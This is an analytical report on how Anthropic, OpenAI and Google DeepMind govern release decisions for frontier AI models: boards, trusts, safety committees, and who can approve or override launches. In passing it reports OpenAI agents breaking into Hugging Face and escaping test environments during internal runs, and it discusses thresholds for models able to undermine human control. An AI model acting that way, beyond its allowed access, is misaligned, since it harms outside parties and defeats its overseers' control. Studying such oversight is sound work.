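The first version of the RSP relied more on rules fixed in advance. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of capability and adequate safeguards were not ready. Applying a rule like that is a fairly narrow job for the RSO, at least when the evidence is clear. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The change made the process more practical and gave more responsibility to the people who judge the argument.

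Version 3.0 went further and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The RSO must now weigh benefits and competitors as well as dangers. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and Risk Reports do give staff, directors and trustees more to examine. But they have fewer fixed commitments to check a decision against.

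The marginal risk rule also appears to date from this version, because it applies to Risk Reports, which did not exist earlier, and later changelog entries do not list it as an addition. Anthropic thus loosened its promise to pause and gave the board and the trust a right to approve in the case where the looser promise matters most.

The changes of 29 April 2026 gave the LTBT a source of information that does not depend on Anthropic's executives. The trustees can now require Anthropic to obtain an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers in consultation with the board, but the trustees must approve the choice. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. These powers do not let the trustees hold back a model while they wait for the review, and reviewers have 30 days to comment.

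The board must consult the LTBT before changing the policy, but it does not need the trustees' approval. In principle, the directors could delete the trust's veto over marginal-risk decisions even if all five trustees objected. The trust's protection against this is its influence over who the directors are.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic disclosed its plans for the board in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It filed the statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026.

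The directors include Daniela Amodei and the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix. The board's committee on safety and risk consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on the filing published by KSL. Neither man works for Anthropic, so the committee could be a useful place for an RSO to take a concern. But version 3.4 of the policy gives the committee no role of its own, and its requirements for approval or notice refer to the whole board.

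The LTBT elects directors through a special Class T share. The trust cannot sell this share, which pays no dividend and carries no claim on profits, so the trustees' income does not rise with the share price. In May 2025 the trust used its power to appoint Hastings, as Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported. When the trust appointed Narasimhan on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now formed a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says the company had promised that this would happen by September 2027. He answers "kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

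The share filing supports only a qualified yes. The co-founders have their own special share, Class F, held through a company named Founder LLC. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The filing divides the seven board seats as follows.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The LTBT | The LTBT |
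| Three | The other shareholders | The co-founders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes |
| One | The LTBT, with the consent of the board's nominating committee | Neither side alone |

Head Topics reports that the founders are likely to control the nominating committee, which can block the LTBT's choice of the seventh director, and that the committee's consent is also needed to remove that director. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is to be a member. Stock exchanges normally expect independent directors to run such a committee, but they exempt companies in which one holder controls the board. Anthropic can use this exemption to put Amodei on the committee because the LTBT controls its board.

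NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, because the trust acts only through the board. If he released a model they considered reckless and they wanted him gone, they could replace their three directors with people who share their view. If the three directors elected by the founders' votes supported him, the seventh director would decide, and the trustees could not replace that director without the nominating committee. Directors do not have to vote with whoever elected them, so the result could differ, but the trust can be sure of filling only three seats, and dismissing him would take four votes.

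Each founder still at the company has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share. Kaplan and McCandlish therefore help choose three of the directors who receive the Reports and, in marginal-risk cases, approve them, which means that a founder serving as RSO helps elect some of his own overseers.

### How others can overrule the trust

A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could also terminate the trust in its original form, Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing an academic paper on the company's structure. According to the paper, Anthropic's arrangement was still better than OpenAI's but had not solved the conflict between mission and profit.

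Critics have long worried that an investor could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, end the trust, install managers who cared only about profit and then sell the shares at a higher price. The founders' 50.1 per cent makes such a takeover much harder, because outsiders cannot outvote them on general matters even if they buy every ordinary share.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new structure. Employees other than the founders are to receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits. The voting weight of these shares depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

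Founders and employees may protect Anthropic's mission better than outside shareholders would, because many of them joined out of concern about AI. But they also own stock and build the models. If they disagreed with the trustees about a profitable launch, they could overrule the trust, and they would have the most to gain from going ahead.

Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose if someone who does not share the mission acquired the Class T share, or if the share ceased to exist. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has expired, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that a newcomer could not replace the whole board in one year.

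### Are the board and the trust an independent check?

Anthropic's description of the trust notes that the legal form of a public benefit corporation does not make directors answerable to the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability by having trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price choose directors. The filing also warns investors that Anthropic may delay or give up profitable opportunities for its mission, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they had not known.

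Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes expensive. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Anthropic announced the recent appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Shah praised his experience in law, governance and international affairs. Anthropic says it wants the trustees to have expertise in AI safety as well. Trustees without that expertise would find it hard to argue with an RSO about the results of a technical test, though they can now ask outside reviewers to do so.

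After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. One difference was that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's have to balance shareholders' interests against the public's.

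Israel's reply is reassuring about the risk that a board acts suddenly and then collapses under pressure from staff and investors, but less so for anyone who wants a board that could remove a chief executive over safety. Trust-elected directors have the same duty to consider shareholders as the other directors, so they may be slower to remove one. Their decision may also be more likely to last, because investors would find it harder to portray them as indifferent to the company's survival.

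Another defence is that a power can matter even if others can override it. An American president's veto still shapes legislation, although two thirds of Congress can overturn it. But the veto is little use against a disciplined supermajority. Similarly, the trust would be strongest when Anthropic's founders disagreed or many employees took its side, and weakest when the founders and staff were united behind a launch.

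## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders, recommends whether a model is safe enough to release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates then makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can stop the release. The SAG has less formal authority than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the power to approve. The SSC has a more direct say over releases than Anthropic's board has under Anthropic's policy.

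OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, dated 15 April, sets the rules for the SAG and management. The SSC's powers rest mainly on agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it changed its corporate structure. Under the new structure, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation that develops and sells the models. Each has its own board, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

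OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite version 2, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had not updated the text by early September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it for practical work and again before release. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. This is vaguer than version 2, under which every covered release goes to the SAG.

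These are the answers to the seven questions under version 2 and the agreements:

| Question | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Covered releases, some internal models, and threat models | All final decisions under the framework | Safety and security in developing and deploying models |
| Which decision right? | Advises on releases. Approves threat models | Approves | Can halt a release. Also has an "effective approval right" of uncertain scope |
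| Who can override? | The chief executive, with no specific duty to record a rejection | The SSC on releases, and the board | No rule |
| What if members disagree or the text is silent? | The chair decides. The chief executive can also act without the SAG | One person decides | No published rule |
| Who appoints? | The chief executive or delegate, for one-year terms | The company's board, whose members the nonprofit's board appoints | Presumably the nonprofit's board |
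| Who writes the evidence? | OpenAI staff. The SAG may ask outside experts for an opinion | The same staff, and the SAG | Company leaders brief the SSC, which can demand more |
| Who changes the rules? | The SAG makes a recommendation on changes to the framework | Decides on those changes | The nonprofit must tell California before it materially changes the SSC's authority |

### How a proposed release reaches the chief executive

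An OpenAI model that may be able to attack reasonably well-defended computer systems from start to finish without a person's help would reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity.

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as internal-only agents that are a substantial advance on earlier systems. In unclear cases, the SAG has the final say on whether the framework applies, which matters because a model outside the framework does not go through any of the later steps.

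Staff run automated tests on the model. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to draw out the dangerous ability or a study by an outside laboratory.

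If the model has reached High, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each one, and the evidence that the safeguards work. It also estimates the residual risk and must state notable limitations in the information. For the cyber model, staff would consider both misuse by criminals and the chance that the model attacks something on its own initiative.

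The SAG then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This aim is sensible when engineers can fix the problem in a week, as with a faulty filter. It may also discourage members from recommending a long delay when the results are worrying but inconclusive.

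The chief executive or his delegate then approves or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to accept the residual risk. In the same document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing this. In practice, the promise depends on the chief executive's judgement. Launching a model after the SAG found its safeguards inadequate would seem to break it, but he makes "all final decisions", so he can conclude that the SAG was wrong and the safeguards are good enough.

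Outsiders might not learn that OpenAI had acted against the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI keeps a record of the SAG's decision and reasoning, and for major releases it publishes its own reasons for deploying, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation or mention an objection. Employees have a better chance of finding out because they may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

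The framework has its own version of Anthropic's marginal risk argument. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and assess that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Some of these conditions, especially the last, are stricter than Anthropic's. However, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its trust when the argument plays a major role, and OpenAI does not reserve the decision for its directors.

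### Who sits on the SAG and what it can do in an emergency

The chief executive or his delegate appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and he can reappoint them. OpenAI says this keeps experienced people on the group while bringing in fresh perspectives. It also means that a member who opposes the chief executive over a launch depends on him or his delegate for reappointment.

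The SAG's chair makes any final decisions that are needed. The framework does not require a vote, so a chair who favoured a release could recommend it even if most other members opposed it. OpenAI would have to document the SAG's reasoning, but the framework does not require it to record dissent.

The SAG cannot delay a launch by refusing to finish its review, even if its members are unanimous. OpenAI says its leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, because the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". A company might reasonably want such a clause so that its chief executive can withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a committee. But he could also use it to launch a model, because the clause isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer.

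OpenAI can ask the SAG to process the report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because staff discover that they had misunderstood a model's safety. The SAG's chair should also coordinate an immediate response with the chief executive or his delegate. This fast track speeds up the SAG's advice but does not let the SAG itself withdraw a model or stop a training run.

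OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority in version 2, in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is probably better at finding weak safeguards, but a drill can show whether the chair and the chief executive can reach each other and agree on a response in time.

### What changed between the 2023 and 2025 frameworks

OpenAI published its first framework, the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It set up the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's summary. Under the framework, management made the decisions and the board of directors could reverse them.

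Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still allows the board, where necessary, to reverse leadership's decisions or require a different course of action. This power appears in an appendix on decision-making, while the framework's introduction refers only to "oversight" by the SSC. In its announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the SAG's guidance goes to leadership "for final decisions" and did not mention the board. Those decisions are final only with respect to the SAG.

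Under the appendix, the SSC gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports and information, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision. On this text alone, the SSC would have to persuade the other directors before it could stop a launch. OpenAI wrote the appendix six months before its agreements with the attorneys general, which give the committee more power.

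Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the Preparedness team carried out research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and summarised this work in regular reports to the SAG. Version 2 replaces the scorecard with Capabilities Reports and adds Safeguards Reports, which give the SAG a fuller account of whether protections work. But it does not assign the reports to a particular team or require their writers to be independent of the people who build the model.

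It therefore matters whether the Preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it in July. OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, it could move the work to product teams without violating version 2.

The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the framework itself. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard decision-making process. In September 2024, however, OpenAI announced that it would develop an integrated safety and security framework and that the SSC would approve it. The company may have meant a different document, but if it meant the Preparedness Framework, version 2 omits the committee's right to approve it.

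The power to amend the framework is especially important for models at the "Critical" threshold. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and set out the safeguards it would require. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising standards when it needed them. OpenAI could answer that it did specify safeguards, but in a separate document. Either way, the halt lasts until OpenAI is satisfied with a standard it writes itself, and version 2 does not require the SSC to approve that standard.

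### How the SSC became a committee of the nonprofit

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that its board had formed the Safety and Security Committee. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member, so he helped oversee decisions he was responsible for. The committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety and security practices, then gave its recommendations to the full board.

OpenAI published those recommendations on 16 September 2024 in *An update on our safety & security practices*. The first was to turn the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Altman was no longer a member, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

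Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and could delay a release until it was satisfied that the company had addressed its safety concerns. The quoted phrase leaves it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch alone or needed the full board to decide.

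When OpenAI restructured a year later, the SSC could have moved to the new company's board, where its members would have owed duties to a business with outside shareholders. The attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the deal on the condition that the SSC stay with the nonprofit.

### What the SSC may halt

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, gives the clearest account of the committee's powers. Under it, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to require measures that reduce risk, up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", including when the model is below the applicable risk thresholds. The committee can therefore halt a launch it considers too dangerous even if it accepts the test results and agrees that the SAG and the chief executive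 applied the Preparedness Framework correctly.

Delaware's conditions are similar. According to the state attorney general's statement, the committee can oversee and review OpenAI's technology development and stop the release of a new product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The California agreement names halting a release as the most drastic measure and does not mention halting a training run. However, it requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The agreement links these actions to the processes and practices for developing and deploying models, so the right could extend to training and internal use. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security".

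It is also unclear whether an "effective" approval right means that every major release has to wait for the committee. The agreement describes the right as consistent with existing practice. OpenAI had described that practice a year earlier as a power to delay, which sounds more like a right to halt. Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman fits a right to approve somewhat better. He mentioned requests for more data before the committee's "final review", which suggests that it routinely reviews models before release.

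The agreement does not expressly say whether the SSC can act without the full board, but the most natural reading is that it can, because the agreement gives the authority to the committee by name and no clause requires a vote of the other directors. The older texts suggest otherwise. OpenAI wrote in 2024 of oversight "along with the full board", and version 2 gave the board the power to reverse decisions. The document most likely to settle the question is the nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which set out the committee's powers. The California agreement quotes one sentence from it, about overseeing and reviewing safety practices, but OpenAI has not released the rest.

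The full board might also try to overrule a halt or reduce the committee's powers. The agreement requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. This implies that such changes are possible, but the promise that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases suggests that the board could not simply abolish that power. A court in San Francisco would settle any disagreement between the parties, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The SSC's power therefore has a firmer basis than the SAG's role, which the chief executive can change by amending the framework.

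The agreement also restricts what directors may consider. On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' interests. OpenAI's rule would make it hard to defend a launch by arguing that delay would cost a billion dollars in sales. A director could still argue that the mission suffers if a less careful rival gets ahead, which in practice may also lead to a launch.

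### Who sits on the SSC now

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. If all four members from 2024 are still serving, the committee now has five.

The California agreement requires the SSC's chair to sit only on the nonprofit's board. Kolter can observe all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, but he has no vote there. This lets him see what the company is planning without sharing its directors' duties to the business.

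In early September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain found that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, the other long-serving members, would therefore be a majority of a five-member committee and also directors of the business it oversees. The mission-only rule is meant to deal with this conflict, and the agreement adds annual training for each board on its directors' duties. Training can remind directors whose interests to put first, but they would still be judging launches they may have helped to plan.

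Both states wanted more separation between the nonprofit's board and the company's. Delaware gives the nonprofit a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano can be the second if he stays off the company's board. California requires at least one "current" director besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. California's attorney general may not have intended to exclude newcomers, since they provide the same separation.

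### Does the SSC make up for the SAG's weakness?

The Future of Life Institute objects that OpenAI's leadership can override the SAG. This is accurate for the SAG itself, since the chief executive can reject all of its advice and still follow the framework.

But giving the SAG a veto would not achieve much by itself, because the CEO also chooses its members every year. He could appoint people likely to agree with him, much as the head of product controlled four votes on the invented committee. To make a veto meaningful, OpenAI would also have to let someone else, such as the SSC, appoint the SAG's members and protect them from removal.

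OpenAI's defenders can reply that the SSC already has a veto and is better placed to use it. Its members are directors rather than employees, its chair has no seat on the company's board, and the attorney general will hear of any material change to its powers. Kolter also testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told the Inquirer in 2025 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But since nobody resisted the requests, they do not show what would happen if Altman were determined to launch.

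The reply also depends on the committee finding out when management rejects the SAG's advice, and Version 2 does not require anyone to tell the committee. If the SAG recommended holding back the cyber model for two months and the chief executive decided to release it the following week, he or his staff would brief the SSC on the safety evaluations, and they could describe the safeguards as adequate without mentioning the SAG's view. A careful chair would ask for the SAG's recommendation. The committee would also have contact with the safety teams, where someone might speak up. A rule that every rejected recommendation goes straight to the SSC would be more reliable than either and would take almost no effort.

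The SSC needs people who can judge the recommendation it receives. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit has an oversight role. But if the SSC has no analysts of its own, it depends on the company to explain the company's tests.

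The nonprofit could use the California agreement to insist on a small technical staff for the SSC. The agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the services and employees the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree about what that includes. The obstacle is that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company, which would have to provide the staff.

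Christiano's appointment adds expertise, since he has spent years studying how AI systems might escape human control. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

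The power to veto releases does not cover internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face breach. However, Version 2 lets OpenAI apply the framework to a model during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, and the SSC's approval right may cover that work too. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes from the test environment. OpenAI has said publicly that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, which is a review after the fact.

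California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If the attorney general proves this, the main failure will have come well before the stage at which the SAG recommends a release or the SSC clearly has the power to halt one.

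## Google DeepMind: the responsibility and safety councils

Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve the release of any model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, but it does not publicly name that body. The three known candidates are the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In February 2025 the company listed all three in its safety framework as examples of bodies that approve plans for handling a risky model. It removed the names that September and has not restored them.

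### Three councils with similar names

| Council | Company level | Chair | Stated remit | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. Periodically reviews how the company implements its framework | February and April 2025 |
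| Trust and Compliance Council | Google, judging by its name | Not published | Not published | February 2025 |

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two DeepMind councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility, is an "internal review group" that works with Legg's council and advises research and product teams. Its remit is broad enough to include launches, but Dragan and colleagues do not mention launches or a power to refuse them.

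The AGI Safety Council's main task is to make recommendations. Two months earlier, however, Google DeepMind had listed it among the bodies that could approve a plan. Both descriptions can be accurate if the council advises at some steps and approves at others.

The Trust and Compliance Council is the hardest of the councils to assess. If it sits at Google rather than within Google DeepMind, it is probably the council most independent from the people who build the Gemini models.

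All the known chairs are executives or senior staff, not independent directors. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind since August 2026 while also being Google's chief AI architect, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. If the ordinary chain of command applies, a DeepMind council that wanted to delay a Gemini model would have to oppose the person in charge of building it.

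### How the governance wording changed

| Version | Date | What needs approval, and from whom | Bodies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | No approver | None |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Response plans, from "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Safety cases, from "the appropriate corporate governance body" | The three councils, as examples for response plans |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Safety cases, from "the appropriate governance function" | None |
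| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Residual risk, including any safety case, from "the appropriate governance function" | None |

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Under *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company itself ("we") would write a response plan when a model's test results reached a warning level. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) credits a Frontier Safety Team with coordinating the work, but that team's job was to do research and refine the framework, not to approve releases.

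Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has the most informative governance section of the four. It names the councils and says the AGI Safety Council will periodically review how the company carries out the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, drops that section. The company still requires approval of safety cases, but no longer of response plans.

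Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) again has a governance section, which is three sentences long. In it, Google describes its internal governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly allocated responsibilities, and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the GovAI team, calls the section thin because it doesn't say who decides what, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

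The company's promises about pausing also weakened. Under version 1.0, if safeguards were not ready in time, the company would put deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 still require approval before some deployments but do not mention putting further development on hold.

According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), version 3.1 was still the newest edition that Google DeepMind listed on 23 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still uses a type of threshold that version 3.1 introduced.

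### What "such as" and "and/or" leave open

Under version 2.0, response plans went to one or more appropriate bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or the Trust and Compliance Council.

"Such as" makes the list illustrative, so an unlisted body, even one made up entirely of product executives, could approve a plan. "And/or" allows approval by one council, any two, or all three. Google DeepMind did not specify who decides which bodies are "appropriate".

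If the Responsibility and Safety Council wanted to hold a model back for two months but the AGI Safety Council was satisfied with the response plan, the wording would let the company treat the AGI Safety Council as the appropriate body and proceed. The wording would also allow an internal rule that all three bodies must agree. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether one council's refusal has any effect.

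Version 2.0 also names the councils as approvers only for response plans. These plans come early, when a model reaches an "alert threshold" set slightly below the dangerous level, and the safety case comes later. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) states that general release would happen only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approved the safety case, but again gives no examples of such a body. The published text therefore does not establish that the three councils approve Google's releases.

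### From a warning to a release

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the one for cybersecurity if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Under version 3.1, such a model would go through these steps:

1. Staff test the model before its first release outside Google. If it reaches the alert threshold, they assess how close it is to the critical level, with internal and outside experts "as needed".
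2. The company writes a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.
3. Staff build safeguards, such as monitoring and user verification, and test whether attackers can get around them. They estimate the residual risk and, because the model has reached a critical level, write a safety case, a documented argument that the severe risks are now acceptable.
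4. The governance function decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. The model cannot go to outside users until it has decided that it is.
5. After release, staff update the safety case if incidents or other new information call for it, and send material updates to the governance function for review.

Step 4 gives the "function" a right to approve, which on paper is more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has over releases. But if the "function" is a single product executive, the rule would add little to an ordinary launch decision.

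Version 3.1 names no approver for the steps before the governance function's approval. Moving an alert threshold may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also postpones the next warning, and no one outside the team has to agree to it. Tests can also be inconclusive. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that its newest model had reached some thresholds. Version 3.1 does not assign the governance function to settle such cases, although the answer determines whether the model needs the function's approval.

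An updated model needs a full new assessment only if it is materially more capable and the company believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The people who make that judgement therefore decide whether the update goes to the governance function.

The governance function can also let the company skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it accepts the residual risk. Even with this exception, the requirement is stricter than in version 2.0, which required approval of the safety case only for general release.

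When staff estimate the residual risk from misuse, they may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. This is the marginal risk argument again, but Google DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's rule on board and trust approval. The same unnamed function makes the decision no matter how much the case relies on competitors' models.

### Use inside Google

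Internal deployment follows the same process only for some risks. The table shows when version 3.1 requires the governance function to accept the residual risk before a model is deployed internally.

| Use of the model | It has reached a misuse level, such as the one for cyberattacks | It has reached a level for automating AI research or for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | No | No |
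| Ordinary use by staff | No | No |
| High-risk use by staff | No | Yes |
| Release outside Google | Yes | Yes |

High-risk use includes building Google's internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. Version 3.0 had instead required approval for "large scale" internal use. The new test covers a five-person team that lets a model rewrite security software, which the old test might have missed. But it may not cover routine use of the same model by thousands of employees.

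Google treats misuse differently because it considers the risk from insiders to be under control, since its employees have passed background checks and work under access restrictions. This is reasonable for biological weapons, where the main fear is a malicious user. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal runs without a malicious employee. Google does have a separate threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. A model that reached it would need approval for high-risk internal use, but one that reached only the cyber threshold would not.

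Even a model that needs no approval for internal use must have adequate security for its weights, including during further development. The company can meet this requirement by reaching the recommended security level or by judging its existing protection adequate. Version 3.1 does not assign that judgement to the governance function.

### The seven questions

| Question | Answer in version 3.1 | Answered? |
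|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | External releases at or above a threshold, and some high-risk internal uses. Not further training | Yes |
| Which decision right? | The "governance function" approves. The councils' rights are not stated | Partly |
| Who can override? | No rule on overriding a refusal or recording an override | No |
| What if members disagree? | "Escalation procedures", with no description | No |
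| Who appoints the members? | No rule on appointment, removal or pay | No |
| Who writes the evidence? | The company, with outside experts in some cases | Partly |
| Who changes the framework? | The company. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | Partly |

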